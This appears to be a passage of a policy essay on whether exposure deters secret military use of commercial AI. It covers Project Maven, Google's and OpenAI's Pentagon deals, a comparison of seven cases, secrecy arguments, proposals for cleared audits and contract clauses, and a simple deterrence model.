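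The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to use software to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone footage, which was arriving faster than analysts could watch it. Google signed a contract to help that September. Conger and Cameron made Google's involvement public about six months later in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, after word had spread on an internal mailing list and angered some employees. The Pentagon refused to clarify Google's role and said it did not name Maven's contractors.

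Google said its software worked on unclassified data, flagged images for people to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". The last phrase should be read narrowly, because Maven had reportedly been in use against the Islamic State since December, and an analyst who reviews a flagged lorry may then recommend a strike on it.

More than 4,000 employees signed a protest letter, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google introduces 'Artificial Intelligence principles' that prohibit its use in weapons* (2018), and several resigned. In June 2018 Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, announced in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (2018) that the company would complete the contract but seek no further Maven work. On the same day Google published principles that ruled out weapons, other technology meant mainly to injure people, and surveillance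 "violating internationally accepted norms". Google said it would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

After Google withdrew from Project Maven, Palantir took over the work, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. Trajectory Magazine's *Google to Separate from Project Maven* had predicted that the withdrawal would probably not delay autonomous weapons.

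Google returned to military work in stages. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, and in February 2025 it dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance. In *Responsible AI*, Google wrote that democracies should lead the global competition in AI and that companies should help create AI that supports national security, but it did not mention that it had dropped the pledge. Bloomberg's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) used screenshots of the old page to show that the pledge had been removed.

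In April 2026 news leaked that Google was negotiating to put Gemini on classified networks. More than 600 employees, over 20 of them directors or vice presidents, asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google confirmed a day later that it had signed. The agreement allows "any lawful government purpose" but states that Gemini is not meant for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. Experts consulted by Nolan (2026) for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* thought this wording put no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, read the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that obstruct a lawful use.

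Google's employees found out about the deal before the company signed it, earlier than they had found out about Maven in 2018, but they achieved less. Current and former staff gave Nolan several reasons. Layoffs have weakened engineers' bargaining position. After Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, said many colleagues did not know about the deal. Google could also point to competitors that had accepted similar terms, and to Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted for refusing them. The closures also make a similar project harder to discover, because employees first heard of Maven on an internal mailing list.

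In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for drone swarms. It cited a lack of resources, but records that Bloomberg reviewed showed the decision followed an internal ethics review. The public did not learn of the withdrawal until April, so public outcry cannot have caused it, though the memory of Maven may have.

The protests have continued but, as far as is known, have not changed the contract. Sofia Liguori resigned in protest at Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries (Biddle (2026), *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Andreas Kirsch, another researcher who left in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no veto over the Pentagon's use of its AI and little knowledge of it, according to 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*. In November two unions asked a British government body to order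 a ballot that could cover about 1,000 DeepMind staff (Bot Mutiny (2026), *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*). Liguori also helped force Google to reverse its gagging of former staff, according to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, though this may help future disclosures more than it affects this contract.

### OpenAI's deleted ban

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The rewritten policy still barred using its service to develop weapons or harm people, but no longer mentioned "military and warfare". OpenAI had not announced the change, and few people noticed until The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) compared the two texts two days later.

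OpenAI said it had deleted its flat ban on military use to make its policy clearer and more readable. It then added that it hoped to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The second explanation fits the deletion better, because the ban was already easy to read.

OpenAI's old ban may not have prevented much military use. The company had earlier declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and custom versions of ChatGPT suggested that American military personnel were already using it for paperwork. Reporters caught the change in policy within days by comparing two public web pages. Finding out what soldiers type into a chatbot is far harder, and nobody has established how much military use came before the change.

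OpenAI did not restore the ban. It signed a Pentagon contract in 2025 and agreed in February 2026 to supply classified networks. This time publicity had an effect. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, at least one senior employee resigned, and chief executive Sam Altman called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The company added its language on tracking Americans within days. The critics had a published text to object to and asked for specific changes, which a company can probably accept more easily than the loss of the contract.

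### Seven cases compared

| Case | Who detected it | How long it had run | What the company did | What happened to the use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Project Maven, 2018 | Google staff, then reporters | About six months | Finished the contract and did not renew it | Moved to Palantir |
| OpenAI's policy change, 2024 | Reporters comparing policy texts | Two days | Kept the new policy | Became openly permitted |
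| Llama and ChatBIT, 2024 | Reuters, from a research paper | At least five months | Called Chinese military use unauthorised, then opened Llama to American agencies | No sign that Chinese work stopped; American use openly permitted |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | The Guardian and its partners | About three years | Cut off some services | Reportedly moving to Amazon |
| Google, Amazon and Nimbus, 2025 | The same journalists, from leaked papers | The contract was about four years old | Denied evading the law | Continued, as far as is known |
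| Claude in the Iran war, 2026 | The Wall Street Journal | Weeks at most | Had already refused to drop two limits; sued over its blacklisting | Moved to other suppliers because of the contract dispute |
| Google's classified agreement, 2026 | A leak during negotiations | Not yet begun | Signed | Became openly permitted |

Google and Microsoft are the only companies in the table that withdrew a service because of exposure. There is no evidence in either case that the armed forces gave up the activity. The Israeli ministry has since moved large parts of its cloud computing to Amazon and Google, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). Given the reported Nimbus terms, the exposure may have left the ministry's data with suppliers that have less power to act.

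Seven cases are too few to show how often exposure works, and they are on the list only because somebody discovered them. Suppose 100 military units consider a hidden use of civilian AI, 40 drop the idea for fear of publicity, and reporters catch six of the 60 that go ahead. Now suppose only 60 units consider it, all of them go ahead without fear of publicity, and reporters again catch six. The public would see six scandals in both scenarios, even though fear of exposure prevented 40 uses in the first and none in the second.

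The cases also differ in kind. OpenAI changed a policy, while Nimbus was a contract whose terms became public without proof of any particular use. The cases can show that military work can continue after a supplier withdraws. They also give some idea of when companies respond. Google gave up Maven when the contract was worth a few million dollars and thousands of its engineers objected, but it kept the 2026 agreement when its competitors had signed similar ones and refusal carried a known penalty.

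### The case for secrecy

People who want these uses kept secret are mostly trying to protect operations. Suppose a military command published how many prompts its analysts sent to a chatbot each month. The figure would be harmless most of the time, but if it tripled shortly before an offensive, an enemy could treat the next jump as a warning. An enemy could also infer from a contract for software that translates one dialect whose calls an army wants to understand. Officials who release such facts cannot know what other information an enemy will combine them with, and AI has made it much faster to combine them. The Pentagon gave this risk as its reason for taking down its weapons-testing reports.

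Disclosure may also burden open societies more than closed ones. Congress could make the Pentagon publish its uses of AI, and reporters could sue if it did not, but no American law could make the PLA do the same. The PLA does reveal some purchases in procurement notices, but it chooses which ones to advertise, and a strict disclosure law would deny American officials that choice. Trajectory Magazine made a related point in 2018, warning that the American military could be at a disadvantage if it held back from AI while adversaries explored it.

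There is good evidence that armed forces may also avoid suppliers that ask questions. DW reported that when the Pentagon chose suppliers for its classified networks in May 2026, it left out Anthropic because of their dispute over restrictions. According to *Google's Gemini AI cleared for classified Pentagon operations*, the advantage of having several suppliers is that no single company's contract terms can hamper military use. The Pentagon said it wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock", which is also an ordinary commercial precaution. A company that monitors its military customers closely could lose them to one that doesn't, or to an open-weight model whose use no company can monitor, and outsiders would then know less than before.

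### Disclosure that protects operations

The Pentagon could delay publishing its monthly totals and combine them across commands, and inspectors could do the same with their findings. An enemy would then get no warning of an offensive, while legislators could still see which kinds of use were growing. But the figures would come too late to stop anything under way at the time. Delay also does little to protect facts that stay sensitive, such as a weakness nobody has fixed.

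Auditors with security clearances could look sooner. The Toda Peace Institute's *When the guardrails come off* asks legislators to create independent, security-cleared technical bodies to verify that contractual safeguards work on classified networks. It also wants AI companies with government contracts to publish which safeguards they have included or waived. The auditors' findings could stay secret, and a list of waived safeguards would reveal little about operations to an enemy. Reporting to a cleared committee also addresses much of the worry about open societies, because the reports can be kept from Beijing.

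A more detailed proposal came from inside Google. *Why I left Google DeepMind* recounts how its author, a former employee, sent a 25-page plan to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who had not acted on it when Google signed. The plan, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, would require human control over each decision to use force and forbid using bulk data to profile people who were not already under individual investigation.

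A neutral auditor, acceptable to both the company and the military, would check compliance with the rule on force. A customer that insisted on "all lawful use" would have to show the company the legal memoranda justifying its intended uses. The customer could use the model for targeting and profiling only in a cloud where the company could monitor and suspend it. The developer would remove those abilities from models supplied to isolated networks.

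A seven-person review body inside the company would judge each relevant contract, normally within ten business days. It could not block a contract, but the company's AI staff would receive a yearly report of how often the chief executive had overruled it. That number would not reveal any operation, and a chief executive might be reluctant to see it rise. But the staff would learn only that something was wrong, not what it was, and legal privilege would keep the body's deliberations confidential.

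The Pentagon would probably have rejected much of this proposal, since it had just blacklisted Anthropic over two limits. Removing abilities is also a weak safeguard, because retraining a model is cheap and a military that held the weights might restore what the developer had taken out. The proposal is right that repurposing a model should cost more than it is worth, but this may be difficult to achieve.

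Rules that bind every supplier would stop an army from avoiding questions by switching companies. Each company now negotiates alone. Lawfare noted that the flexible agreements many companies reportedly use contain only the safeguards the parties write into them. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) argues that companies' limits are mostly signalling unless backed by enforceable technical and contractual safeguards.

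A common clause is feasible. In June 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, published a revised draft clause covering language models that process government data, and Lawfare called it a dramatic improvement on the first version. But the clause is meant to protect the government's data from suppliers, and it doesn't help suppliers or auditors check the government. Rules for suppliers also wouldn't cover an army that downloads an open-weight model. To cover that case, the military unit using the model would have to be the one required to report it.

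### Whether openness makes military use normal

The Pentagon would not name the companies working on Maven in 2018, but in 2026 it announced eight suppliers in a press release. OpenAI, Google and Meta now openly permit military work that their published rules once excluded. Someone who hoped exposure would shame companies into giving up this work could conclude that it has only made them comfortable doing it.

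The timing suggests that exposure played a smaller part in these changes. OpenAI deleted its ban before anyone reported on it, and Google dropped its pledge almost seven years after the Maven protests. Meta opened Llama to American agencies three days after the ChatBIT report, but a decision of that size was probably already under way. Large contracts, competition with China and pressure from the Pentagon explain more. Exposure may have helped by showing companies that bad publicity passes. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan thought Google was hoping that people had moved on after the anger at OpenAI. The researcher also feared that permissive contracts would be hard to tighten once they became normal.

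Selling AI to the military has become normal. The public knows that Gemini is going onto classified networks but not what analysts ask it to do there. A company that has sold openly to the military has less reason to fear the discovery of its contract, and can truthfully say that it announced the relationship long ago.

More detailed disclosure can work against this, but only if people pay attention. OpenAI published part of its agreement and had to improve it. More of Google's agreement is public, according to Nolan. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, judged its terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence, yet it has drawn less scrutiny. A legislature can also set rules for military use that is open, which is difficult while officials deny that the use exists.

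### What deterrence requires

Exposure can deter a hidden use only if the user thinks it likely enough and costly enough. Let G be what a military unit gains by using civilian AI secretly, p the chance of exposure, and C the cost to the unit if that happens. The unit has reason to hold back if

pC > G

With G = 10 and C = 40, the chance of exposure has to be above 25% to deter the unit. If exposure only leads the supplier to withdraw, and the unit spends 4 on moving to another, then C is 4 and even certain exposure would not deter it. Better detection would not help until someone raised C.

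The speed of detection also matters. If reporters or auditors have a 2% chance of discovering the use in any month, the cumulative chance doesn't pass 25% until month 15. A unit that needs only six months has about an 11% chance of being discovered before it finishes, though later exposure could still do damage. Microsoft's customer had about three years before it was exposed.

A company will turn down military work only if the expected harm from exposure outweighs the value of the contract and the government's penalty for refusing combined. In 2018 Google faced no obvious penalty for leaving Maven, and losing engineers would have been expensive. By 2026 the Pentagon had shown, in its treatment of Anthropic, how it could penalize a company for refusing. Exposure also harms a company less when its competitors do the same work openly.

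Past exposure can make later detection less likely, as may have happened when Google closed its mailing lists. Penalties imposed directly on the armed forces are harder for them to escape. When the Dutch review committee issued a binding order for the intelligence services to delete five large collections of data, the services could not have avoided it by changing software suppliers.
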